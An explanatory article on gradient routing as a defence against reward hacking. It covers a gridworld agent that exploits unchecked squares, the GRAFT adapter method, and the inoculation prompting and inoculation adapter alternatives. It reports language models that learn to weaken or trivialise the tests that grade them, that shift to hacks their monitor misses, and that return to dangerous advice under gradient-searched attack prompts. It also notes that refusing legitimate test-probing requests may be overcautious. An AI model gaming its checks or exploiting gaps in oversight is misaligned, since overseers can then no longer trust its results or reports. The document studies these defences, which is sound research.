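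Suppose both squares are unchecked, the ghost is two steps away, the diamond is four, and rewards shrink by 3% per step. No reward can then make the diamond the agent's best choice, because reaching either one produces the same record and therefore the same reward, r. The ghost is worth 0.97²·r, or about 0.94r, and the diamond 0.97⁴·r, or about 0.89r. If r is positive, the agent does better by going to the ghost. If r is zero, it has no reason to go to either, and if r is negative, it does best by avoiding both (assuming that reaching nothing earns 0).

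The claim is therefore correct, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that the reward can use only the recorded outcome. A reward function with access to the whole grid could give a reward of 1 for the diamond and −1 for the ghost, so the limit comes from what the overseer can observe.

The other assumption is that the agent sees the flags. Suppose it couldn't see them, and the developer checked 10% of squares, giving −19 for a checked ghost and 1 for any other square the agent reached. A ghost would then earn 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−19) = −1 on average, and a diamond would earn 1. These are the rewards the developer wants, although learning from rare, large penalties would be slow. Scarce checks therefore make the goal impossible to specify only if the agent knows where the checks are.

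### Two experts and a gate

The agent's network turns the state s (the positions and flags) into probabilities for the four moves. Its main layer combines two experts:

MoE(s) = Γ(s)·E_D(s) + (1 − Γ(s))·E_G(s)

E_D is the diamond expert and E_G is the ghost expert, and each outputs 256 numbers. The gate, Γ, is a third small network that outputs a number between 0 and 1. The experts' weights, Γ and 1 − Γ, are never negative and add up to 1, so the weighted sum is a convex combination. A final linear layer converts this sum into scores for the moves. Both experts run at every step, unlike the experts in large language models.

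Training uses REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes the moves in an episode more likely if the episode earned more reward than expected, and less likely if it earned less. The reward is 1 for reaching either object and 0 for reaching neither, so reaching the ghost earns 1 even when the episode is checked.

When the agent reaches a checked diamond, the program blocks the reward's gradient at the outputs of the ghost expert and the gate, so within the mixture layer only the diamond expert learns from the episode. When the agent reaches a checked ghost, only the ghost expert learns. The final linear layer comes after the point where gradients are blocked, so it learns from every episode.

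The gate has its own loss in checked episodes, averaged over the T steps:

L_gate = −(1/T)·Σ log Γ(sₜ) if the agent reached the diamond

L_gate = −(1/T)·Σ log(1 − Γ(sₜ)) if it reached the ghost

The paper prints this loss without the minus signs, presumably a misprint, because the loss as printed would train the gate to pick the wrong expert. If the gate outputs 0.7 at one step on the way to a checked ghost, the loss for that step is −log 0.3, or about 1.2. If it outputs 0.1, the loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.1. In effect, the gate learns to predict which object the agent is heading for.

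This loss is an extra term computed from the labels, so the experiment doesn't strictly fit the 2025 definition of mechanistic supervision, which requires an unchanged training loss. But the reward doesn't depend on the labels, so the agent gets no extra reward for behaving differently where nobody checks.

In an unchecked episode, the program applies no masks and no gate loss, and the gate and both experts learn from the reward. As in any mixture-of-experts layer, an expert with a larger weight learns more. If the gate outputs 0.1 on the way to an unchecked ghost, the ghost expert's gradient is multiplied by 0.9 and the diamond expert's by 0.1. This is a visible form of absorption, since labelled episodes have trained the gate to route the gradients in unlabelled ones.

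Gradient routing works here only if the gate treats unchecked squares like checked ones. Cloud and colleagues found that the experts had specialised even in states where neither square was checked. This was not guaranteed, because the gate can also see the flags and could have learned to separate the experts only when the flags were on.

The finished agent is steered by setting Γ to 1 in every state. The diamond expert then chooses the moves with no influence from the ghost expert.

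### Why ordinary training and filtering fail

Cloud and colleagues compared routing against two baselines, ordinary training on all episodes ("naive training" in the paper) and data filtering. Both baselines used a single expert and no gate. The table shows the reward each method gives for the four recorded outcomes.

| Recorded outcome | Gradient routing | Ordinary training | Data filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
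| Reached nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reached an unchecked square | 1 | 1 | Episode discarded |
| Reached a checked diamond | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reached a checked ghost | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Each method trained for 328 million moves. The test used 512 random grids and the objects' true values, 1 for the diamond and −1 for the ghost, with a discount of 3% per step. With 1% of squares checked, the diamond expert performed usefully and beat both baselines. With 5% checked, it did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much checking.

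Ordinary training produced an agent that went to the ghost whenever the ghost was unchecked and nearer than the diamond. Each object is equally likely to be nearer, so with almost no checks, this agent's gains and losses should roughly cancel. More checking raised the baselines' scores, largely because more of the test grids then had flags on. An ordinary agent trained with 30% checking can therefore match the average score of a routed agent trained with 5% checking and still go to nearby ghosts that nobody checks.

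In this particular world, a developer could probably correct the ordinary agent by turning every flag on after training. Cloud and colleagues intend the flags to represent information that the supervisor can't access, which rules out this shortcut. A real model might use many small clues to infer whether anyone can check its work, and a developer couldn't easily fake them all.

Data filtering trains the agent only on episodes whose outcome is fully known. With less than 40% checking, the agent never learned to always take the shortest path to the diamond, however long it trained. Cloud and colleagues point out that the episodes left after filtering are not a random sample, so training on them is not guaranteed to converge.

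At 10% checking, both squares are unchecked in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of grids. In those grids, the filter skews the sample by keeping only the episodes in which the agent wanders for 32 steps without reaching an object and earns nothing. The agent never gets a reward for approaching an unchecked diamond, so it has to generalise from the few checked ones.

Cloud and colleagues also tested an "oracle" filter to separate this problem from the shortage of labels. The oracle breaks the rules of the environment by identifying the object in every episode, but it trains on only a random fraction p of the episodes. It learned to go to the diamond in nearly all cases, so ordinary filtering fails because of which episodes it loses, not how many.

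At 10% checking, the oracle version needed three to four times as many training steps as routing to reach the same performance, but with enough training it overtook the routed agent by about 0.2 points per episode. The routed agent almost never seeks out the ghost, but it walks into a ghost that is on its shortest path to the diamond. If the ghost stands directly between the agent and the diamond, a detour takes two extra steps and reduces the reward by about 6%, while walking straight on loses the episode. Nothing in the routed agent's training made a ghost worth less than a diamond. Switching off the ghost expert removes the agent's tendency to seek ghosts but does not make it avoid them.

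### A simpler fix for ordinary training

*Interpreting Gradient Routing's Scalable Oversight Experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a reproduction in which ordinary training with early stopping performed about as well as routing. Without early stopping, the ordinary agent's true performance rose at first, then fell as it learned to exploit the unchecked squares. Early stopping meant reserving some checked episodes for evaluation, ending training when the score on them stopped improving, and keeping the best version of the agent.

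When 1% of episodes were checked, half of the checked episodes were used for training and half for evaluation. With this split, early stopping did slightly worse than routing over eight runs because the ordinary agent's best performance was lower. The two were roughly equal at other levels of checking, although the routing values for that comparison were read off the original graph.

It isn't obvious why early stopping should work. The reserved episodes are all checked, so an agent that misbehaves only when unchecked would still score well on them. Perhaps scores on checked episodes level off before the agent learns to exploit the unchecked ones, so the rule happens to stop training in time. A developer couldn't count on this order elsewhere, or confirm it without labels for the unchecked episodes. Still, the result weakens the claim that this task needs routing, because the original baselines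 trained for a fixed number of steps, well past the point where the ordinary agent performed best.

### Which ingredients matter

Cloud and colleagues removed the routing and the learned gate one at a time, and found that stable performance needed both. Without routing, the experts did not specialise reliably. With the gate fixed at 0.5, the experts showed some specialisation early in training, but on average it faded.

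The fading makes sense because, with a fixed gate, every unchecked episode trains both experts with equal weight, whichever object the agent reached. Only checked episodes separate the experts, and at low levels of checking they are far outnumbered by unchecked ones. With a learned gate, unchecked episodes can maintain the separation.

Cloud and colleagues suggest that routing protects the experts from the gate's early mistakes. At first the gate may give most of the weight to the wrong expert, but the mask lets only the right one learn from a checked episode. They did not test this explanation directly. Fixing the gate at 0.5 also means the gate's loss has no effect, so the ablations don't show whether a learned gate would work without that loss.

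### Acting without the ghost expert

The method works only if the agent still acts coherently after an expert is removed. During training, the gate gives the diamond expert most of the control when the agent is heading for the diamond, which will usually be when the diamond is nearer. Once the ghost expert is removed, the diamond expert must also choose the moves when the ghost is nearer. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general reason for a module to perform well in situations that another module used to handle.

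The diamond expert worked on its own in this grid, probably because the right move depends on little more than the diamond's direction. In a harder task, the two experts might divide the work so that neither could act alone. For example, if one part of a robot's controller had learned both to reach for the wrong object and to keep the robot balanced, deleting that part would make the robot fall over.

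Further training could repair such damage, but it might also bring back the unwanted behaviour. Cloud and colleagues distinguish between a capability, such as finding the shortest path to a ghost, and a disposition, which determines whether the agent takes that path. If deletion removes a capability from the features the network computes, the developer can freeze those features and safely train new layers on top of them, but capabilities are often entangled.

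Dispositions may be easier to separate, but they are also easy to retrain. In the grid, more training with the same reward would soon teach the diamond expert to visit ghosts, since reaching one still earns a reward of 1. After deletion, the developer would have to use the agent as it is or fine-tune it only on reliably labelled episodes.

The experiment is also very small, with a network of roughly 276,000 parameters, judging by its layer sizes and assuming four input values per square. The diamond and the ghost differ only in name, so neither goal is harder to learn than the other. The checks are always correct and fall on squares at random, unlike most real labels. In later work on language models, Ward and colleagues addressed the coherence requirement by switching off the part of the network they planned to delete during some of the training.

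## Can gradient routing keep a language model from learning to reward hack?

Gradient routing has kept language models from learning to reward hack in several small experiments, including kinds of hack that a monitor never flags. The method, gradient routing adapter fine-tuning (GRAFT), sends what the model learns from flagged attempts to an adapter that the developer deletes after training. It doesn't always work, and a simpler method that changes only the prompt worked equally well in one version of the main experiment.

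The gridworld agent started from random parameters, whereas a language model usually begins reinforcement learning after pretraining. In 2024, Cloud and colleagues doubted that routing could work so late in training. They had tried and failed to turn Expand, Route, Ablate into a fine-tuning method for removing abilities, and one of them suspected that a model's ways of representing concepts are already settled by then. GRAFT, which Ward and colleagues published in October 2026, has an easier task because it tries to separate only what the model learns next, leaving what it learned earlier in place.

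### Two adapters on a frozen model

GRAFT freezes the pretrained model and adds two adapters of equal size, a retain adapter and a forget adapter. Each consists of a few extra neurons beside every feedforward layer, so the layer computes

y = F(x) + R(x) + G(x)

where F is the frozen layer, R is the retain adapter and G is the forget adapter. Both adapters start with an output of zero. In the 8-billion-parameter model that Ward and colleagues trained, each has 64 neurons per layer, and together they add about 0.7% to the model's parameters.

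| Attempt | Adapters running | Retain adapter learns | Forget adapter learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor flags it | Both | No | Yes, with double weight |
| The monitor doesn't flag it | Both | Yes | Yes |
| Anchor attempt | Retain only | Yes | No |

Without the double weight, training would reinforce a flagged hack about half as strongly as one the monitor misses, which would act as a mild penalty for getting caught. The standard optimiser tends to cancel such changes of scale because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. Ward and colleagues therefore calculate that size from the gradients as they would be without routing.

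Anchor training prepares the retain adapter to work alone after the deletion. Ideally, the anchor attempts come from tasks where hacking is impossible, because the retain adapter learns from all of them.

Ward and colleagues also tried low-rank adapters, which separated the behaviours less well. Two low-rank adapters on the same matrix W give (W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)x. If the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ could each be any matrix, they would receive the same gradient, and every unflagged attempt would change them in the same way. Separate neurons don't have this problem. In GRAM, the type of module made little difference, perhaps because its modules rarely run together during training.

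### What each adapter learns from four answers

Ward and colleagues use a common reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO. For each prompt, the model produces a group of answers, and the algorithm gives each one an advantage, which measures how its reward compares with the rest of the group. As in REINFORCE, answers that do better than expected become more likely. GRAFT calculates the advantage as

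advantage = (reward − average reward of the unflagged answers) / standard deviation of all rewards

In one of the paper's toy tasks, the model answers simple questions about objects. A correct answer earns 1.0, and the flawed reward adds 0.1 for an emphatic word such as "actually" or "indeed". The monitor flags "actually" but misses "indeed". Suppose the model gives four answers when asked the colour of a banana. The rewards for the unflagged answers average 1.05, and the population standard deviation of all four rewards is 0.42. The last two columns show each advantage multiplied by its weight for that column's adapter.

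| Answer | Reward | Flagged | Advantage | Retain adapter | Forget adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 1.0 | No | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Actually yellow | 1.1 | Yes | 0.12 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Indeed yellow | 1.1 | No | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Actually green | 0.1 | Yes | −2.26 | 0 | −4.52 |

GRPO normally subtracts the whole group's average reward from each answer's reward. GRAFT leaves flagged answers out of the average because they tend to earn more than the others. Suppose two honest answers earn 1.0 each and two flagged ones earn 1.1 each. The ordinary average is 1.05, so both honest answers get an advantage of −1. The retain adapter learns only from those two answers, so it would learn to avoid correct answers. With GRAFT's average of 1.0, the honest answers get an advantage of zero.

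In the banana group, though, the retain adapter still learns to slightly prefer the missed hack to the honest answer, as it would under filtering. Filtering does not prevent missed hacks in these toy tasks, so if GRAFT does, the forget adapter must be preventing them while it is running.

### A number game with an editable test

In the main experiment, Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in an environment from *Countdown-Code* (2026). The model has to combine a list of numbers arithmetically to reach a target. It submits both a solution and the program that tests it, and earns full reward if the solution passes. It can also earn that reward by weakening the test or swapping in an easier problem. The monitor catches every attempt that makes the test trivial, but no other kind of hack. Before reinforcement learning, fine-tuning had brought the model's hack rate to 4.7%, so that there would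 be some hacks to reinforce.

With no precautions, the model learned to make the test trivial on most attempts, and two of the three runs collapsed. With a penalty for flagged attempts, it stopped doing this but learned to remove one of the test's rules, on about 26% of attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who could see only the reward and the monitor's flags might have concluded that the model trained with the penalty didn't hack.

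With GRAFT, the model made the test trivial on up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were running. After the deletion, its total hack rate averaged 1.6% over eight runs. The kinds of hack the monitor misses never became more common than at the start. When Ward and colleagues let every attempt update both adapters and then deleted one, the model still hacked on about 22% of attempts, so the low rate depends on the routing.

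They measured honest ability on a version of the game in which hacking is impossible. They report a gain of roughly 16 percentage points over the starting model in the text, but a table in the appendix lists 79.2% for GRAFT and 60.2% for the starting model, a gain of 19 points. The improvement is substantial by either figure, and it matched that of the best other method.

Anchor training contributed little here. The anchor tasks were ordinary programming puzzles, with 64 attempts for every 1,024 attempts at the number game. Without anchor training, GRAFT solved 77.8% of the problems and hacked on 0.4% of attempts. Ward and colleagues suspect that anchoring would matter more in runs longer than these 200-step ones.

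Training on the anchor puzzles alone also produced no hacking, but it improved performance on the number game only slightly. The resulting model did better than GRAFT on other programming tasks. It solved 75.1% of HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, compared with 68.9% for GRAFT and 60.5% for the starting model. On puzzles like the anchor tasks, it passed an average of 46.4% of the hidden tests, compared with 31.3% for GRAFT. A developer who already has enough tasks that can't be hacked may therefore do better to train on those. GRAFT is more useful when the model has to learn a particular task whose reward can be hacked.

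The forget adapter also learned hacking that extended beyond the number game. On those puzzles, with editable tests, the model hacked 39.6% of the time with both adapters on and 9.9% with the forget adapter deleted, close to the starting model's 11.5%. Most of these hacks were of a kind impossible in the number game. But when Ward and colleagues made the prompts less like the original ones, hacking rose above the starting model's level in only one of five versions. In the other four, deleting the forget adapter lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points, so the adapter probably held some useful skills too.

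### Six toy environments

Ward and colleagues also trained SmolLM2-135M, a much smaller model, on six toy tasks: repeating a phrase, adding numbers, sorting a list, and answering three kinds of simple question. Half of the prompts in each task don't allow hacking. The researchers chose hacks and monitors for which a penalty fails, so the experiments show how GRAFT behaves when a penalty fails but not how often that happens.

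Penalties and filtering both produced models whose hacks were almost all ones the monitor misses. GRAFT's models had the lowest hack rates after the deletion, and on average they still did better than the starting model at the intended tasks. While both adapters were running, GRAFT's models hacked freely and did not learn to avoid the monitor. This result is the clearest support for keeping the monitor out of the reward.

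That separation was incomplete, however. Ward and colleagues had trouble finding anchor tasks that were different enough from the originals but still useful to such a small model, so they used the same tasks for anchoring and subtracted 2 from the reward of flagged attempts. These made up a fifth of each batch, so the retain adapter got some training against the monitor. Without anchoring, the average hack rate was still very low, but performance on the intended task fell to nearly zero in two environments and below the starting model's level in another. A model that can barely do a task may also be unable to hack it, so the low hack rates are weaker evidence in those cases.

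Ward and colleagues weakened the monitor by making it miss a random share of the hacks it could recognise, until it flagged only one in ten. GRAFT had lower hack rates than a penalty at every detection rate, and often reduced hacking considerably even at the lowest. But it often did worse at the intended task.

### Where GRAFT fails

GRAFT fails completely on one version of the sorting task. The prompts that allow hacking look almost the same as those that don't, so the model learns to hack on all of them. It then never produces an honest attempt that training could reinforce. A penalty does slightly better because it makes honest sorting worthwhile on at least some prompts. Routing doesn't change the reward, so it can't help a model discover good behaviour that the reward discourages.

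GRAFT also failed in the addition task when Ward and colleagues reversed which hacks the monitor could detect, with the retained model hacking about 60% of the time. The same reversal made little difference in two other tasks, which they attribute to the monitor still catching a substantial share of the hacks.

That share is hard to judge in advance. The reversed monitor in the addition task flags the same words as the one in the banana example, where GRAFT worked. In both tasks, it would catch roughly a fifth of the hacks the model produces before training. The result seems to depend on which hacks become common during training, and on whether what the forget adapter learns from flagged hacks carries over to the rest. A developer can't check either without some way to find the hacks the monitor misses.

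Developers can also combine GRAFT with penalties. A developer with several monitors could use one to set the reward and another to route gradients. Ward and colleagues recommend weighing the risk of hidden hacking against the better task performance that a penalty often brings.

### A larger model and recorded attempts

The largest test used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recordings of stronger models doing programming tasks over many steps. Half of the recordings contained reward hacking. A fifth of the hacking recordings were labelled, and these updated only the forget adapter. The remaining recordings were unlabelled, and 44% of them contained hacking. The anchor data was a random 1% of the unlabelled recordings, hacks included. Including hacks is safer here than in reinforcement learning, because a model that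 learns a little hacking can't add more hacks to a fixed dataset.

They then gave the model 99 new tasks with flawed grading and a prompt telling it to exploit the flaws. The GRAFT model never did, and it solved as many tasks honestly as a model trained on perfectly filtered recordings. The model trained on filtered recordings hacked on about 30% of the tasks, as did Qwen3-32B without further training. Without routing, the rate was about 80%.

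Without the special prompt, the test hardly distinguished between the methods, because nearly all of them hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks. This includes the version of GRAFT without routing, which also solved more tasks honestly. Each method had only one training run, and zero hacks in 99 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The labelled hacks were a random sample, unlike the ones a real monitor would flag.

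GRAFT hacked less than a model that had never seen a hack in its training recordings, which is surprising. This is possibly because the adapters learned to oppose each other. Suppose the forget adapter, with its doubled updates, adds 3 to the model's tendency to hack, but an increase of only 1 would fit the unlabelled recordings. The retain adapter then learns to subtract 2, and this effect remains after the forget adapter is deleted. Ward and colleagues don't test this explanation. They warn that refusing to hack on request may be undesirable, since a user might have a legitimate reason to ask, such as checking a test for weaknesses.

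### Why don't missed hacks teach the retain adapter?

Ward and colleagues suggest three mechanisms, the simplest of which they call preempting exploration. A model that already earns full reward with a hack the monitor catches gains nothing by switching to one the monitor misses. Training also reinforces the common hack far more often than the rare one, so the rare one stays rare. This fits the number game, where another hack emerged after a penalty removed the common one, but none emerged under GRAFT, which left the common hack alone. Preempting exploration doesn't explain the toy environments in which the model kept producing hacks the monitor missed throughout training. It also can't explain the 32B result, because that model was trained on a fixed dataset.

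Inoculation would make each missed hack produce a smaller update, because the forget adapter already makes the hack likely. Suppose a single score determines the probability p that the model hacks. Training on a hack then raises the score in proportion to 1 − p. If the forget adapter has raised p from 0.2 to 0.95, 1 − p falls from 0.8 to 0.05.

The effect should be weaker in reinforcement learning, because a more likely hack is also sampled more often. Ignoring GRPO's rescaling, the average push is proportional to p(1 − p), which falls only from 0.16 to 0.05. If p rose from 0.05 to 0.5, the average push would grow. Inoculation can therefore backfire if the forget adapter makes missed hacks common but not nearly certain.

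Absorption would reduce the retain adapter's share of each update, because the forget adapter already contains features for hacking.

The evidence doesn't show how much inoculation and absorption each contribute. In the 32B test, GRAFT did better than a method with a fixed adapter for hacking, which can inoculate but can't absorb anything new. This suggests that absorption contributes, but the result comes from a single run. Exploratory measurements of gradient sizes in the toy environments did not clearly support absorption. Recording the total size of each missed hack's update and the retain adapter's share of it throughout training would help to separate the two effects.

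### Inoculation with a prompt, an adapter or a vector

Inoculation prompting is the simplest alternative to GRAFT. During training, the developer adds an instruction that permits or requests the unwanted behaviour, then removes it before release. The model learns to misbehave when given the instruction, and misbehaves much less without it. The method adds no parameters and doesn't need a monitor during training. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) notes that Anthropic has used it in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6.

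In the main version of the number game, inoculation prompting reduced hacking but did not eliminate it, and the model solved fewer problems than with GRAFT. When only half of the prompts allowed hacking, inoculation prompting matched GRAFT on both measures. *Countdown-Code* also reports that inoculation prompting worked very well on Qwen3-8B, which hacked on nearly every attempt with the instruction and almost never without it. The main comparison may be somewhat unfair to inoculation prompting, because Ward and colleagues tuned the learning rate for GRAFT but not for inoculation prompting. They instead reused the rate they had chosen for training without any precautions, and most runs at that rate collapsed.

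The main weakness of inoculation prompting is that the behaviour remains in the model, and a user can bring it back by typing the original instruction or something like it. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Inoculation Adapters* that even a prompt telling the model that it is not malicious can do this, because the prompt resembles the original instruction.

Their alternative replaces the prompt with an adapter. The developer trains this inoculation adapter only on examples of the unwanted behaviour, then freezes it. A second adapter learns the real task while the first is active, and the developer removes the first at the end. Because the inoculation adapter is frozen while the second adapter trains, hacks that nobody has labelled can only update the adapter that the developer will keep. In GRAFT, the forget adapter keeps learning alongside the retain adapter, so it can learn from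 these unlabelled hacks.

An inoculation adapter can also work where no prompt would. Riché and colleagues trained a model on French text written in a cipher that the model couldn't produce on request. They wanted it to learn to answer in French but not to use the cipher. Inoculation prompting didn't stop it from learning the cipher, but the adapters did. In a control experiment, a random adapter of the same size had almost no effect, so an adapter has to carry the unwanted behaviour to work.

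Across nine experiments, the basic inoculation adapter strongly suppressed unwanted behaviour but preserved less of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting did. Versions that learned when to apply the adapter preserved more of the wanted behaviour, but they suppressed less of the unwanted behaviour and left more hidden triggers. Riché and colleagues acknowledge that their results are too uncertain to show how much better any of these adapters is than the best existing methods.

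Preventative steering serves the same purpose using a vector, a fixed list of numbers that the developer adds to the model's internal activity during training and removes afterwards. The vector pushes the model towards the unwanted behaviour while it trains. In the number game, this reduced hacking less than GRAFT did. Ward and colleagues also cite a blog post describing a small experiment in which a steering vector was used to initialise two adapters, one leaning towards hacking and the other away from it, so that training needed no labels. Deleting the first adapter lowered the hack rate from 53% to 20%. But starting the adapters the wrong way round gave 22%, so it is unclear how much the vector contributed.

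### A test by another team

Africa and Holmes ran GRAFT on three newer models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on answers about extreme sports. Some answers gave reckless advice, but all included historical background, which the model was supposed to learn to include. The table shows how dangerous the models' advice was afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how often they included the background. Africa and Holmes's own method, neologism inoculation prompting, replaces the English instruction with a new token that users can't type.

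| Method | Danger: Qwen | Gemma | OLMo | Background: Qwen | Gemma | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precautions | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 89.7% | 94.5% | 49.5% |
| Inoculation prompting | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 19.3% | 14.3% | 25.8% |
| Inoculation prompting, with safe answers mixed in | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 96.7% | 85.8% | 58.7% |
| Inoculation adapter | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 2.5% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
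| GRAFT | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 89.2% | 12.7% | 75.7% |
| Neologism inoculation prompting | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 98.5% | 89.2% | 48.8% |

GRAFT suppressed the dangerous advice best on all three models, but on Gemma it also lost most of the historical background. Africa and Holmes attribute this loss to the flagged answers, which contained both the advice and the background. Only the forget adapter learned from those answers, so deleting it removed some of the wanted behaviour too. The same could happen when a reward hack is mixed with useful work, as in a program that solves most of a problem properly but cheats on the last step.

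GRAFT was also harder to train. With the original learning rate, every Gemma run diverged, so Africa and Holmes tuned the rate separately for each model. Even then, GRAFT failed in three of 11 further combinations of model and task. Training diverged in one, the forget adapter didn't hold the unwanted behaviour in another, and the model wrote nonsense after the deletion in the third.

In one further task, the models wrote programs that pass only the visible test. After fine-tuning without precautions, OLMo did this on 87.1% of new problems. GRAFT lowered the rate to 4.7%, and OLMo wrote correct programs for 49.9% of the problems, compared with 55.6% under neologism inoculation prompting. On Gemma, GRAFT lowered the rate from 98.5% to 2.3%, but 32.3% of the programs were correct, compared with 62.8% under neologism inoculation prompting. Qwen's training diverged.

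Africa and Holmes also tried to bring the dangerous advice back with prompts written by a search program that had access to the model's gradients. GRAFT resisted these prompts much better than neologism inoculation prompting did. Under the most effective prompts, at most 2.5% of the GRAFT models' answers were believable dangerous advice, compared with up to 70.5% for neologism inoculation prompting on Gemma. Deleting an adapter therefore seems to remove more of the behaviour than hiding it behind a token does, at least when tested with prompt-based attacks.

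The test flagged every harmful answer, so it gives little evidence of whether GRAFT can cope with a monitor that misses some, which is its main purpose. It also used only supervised fine-tuning. The largest test of GRAFT in reinforcement learning is still the number game, where the monitor was a simple rule with a known gap. Ward and colleagues did not try a language model as the monitor. A developer would probably use one, and its mistakes would be harder to predict.
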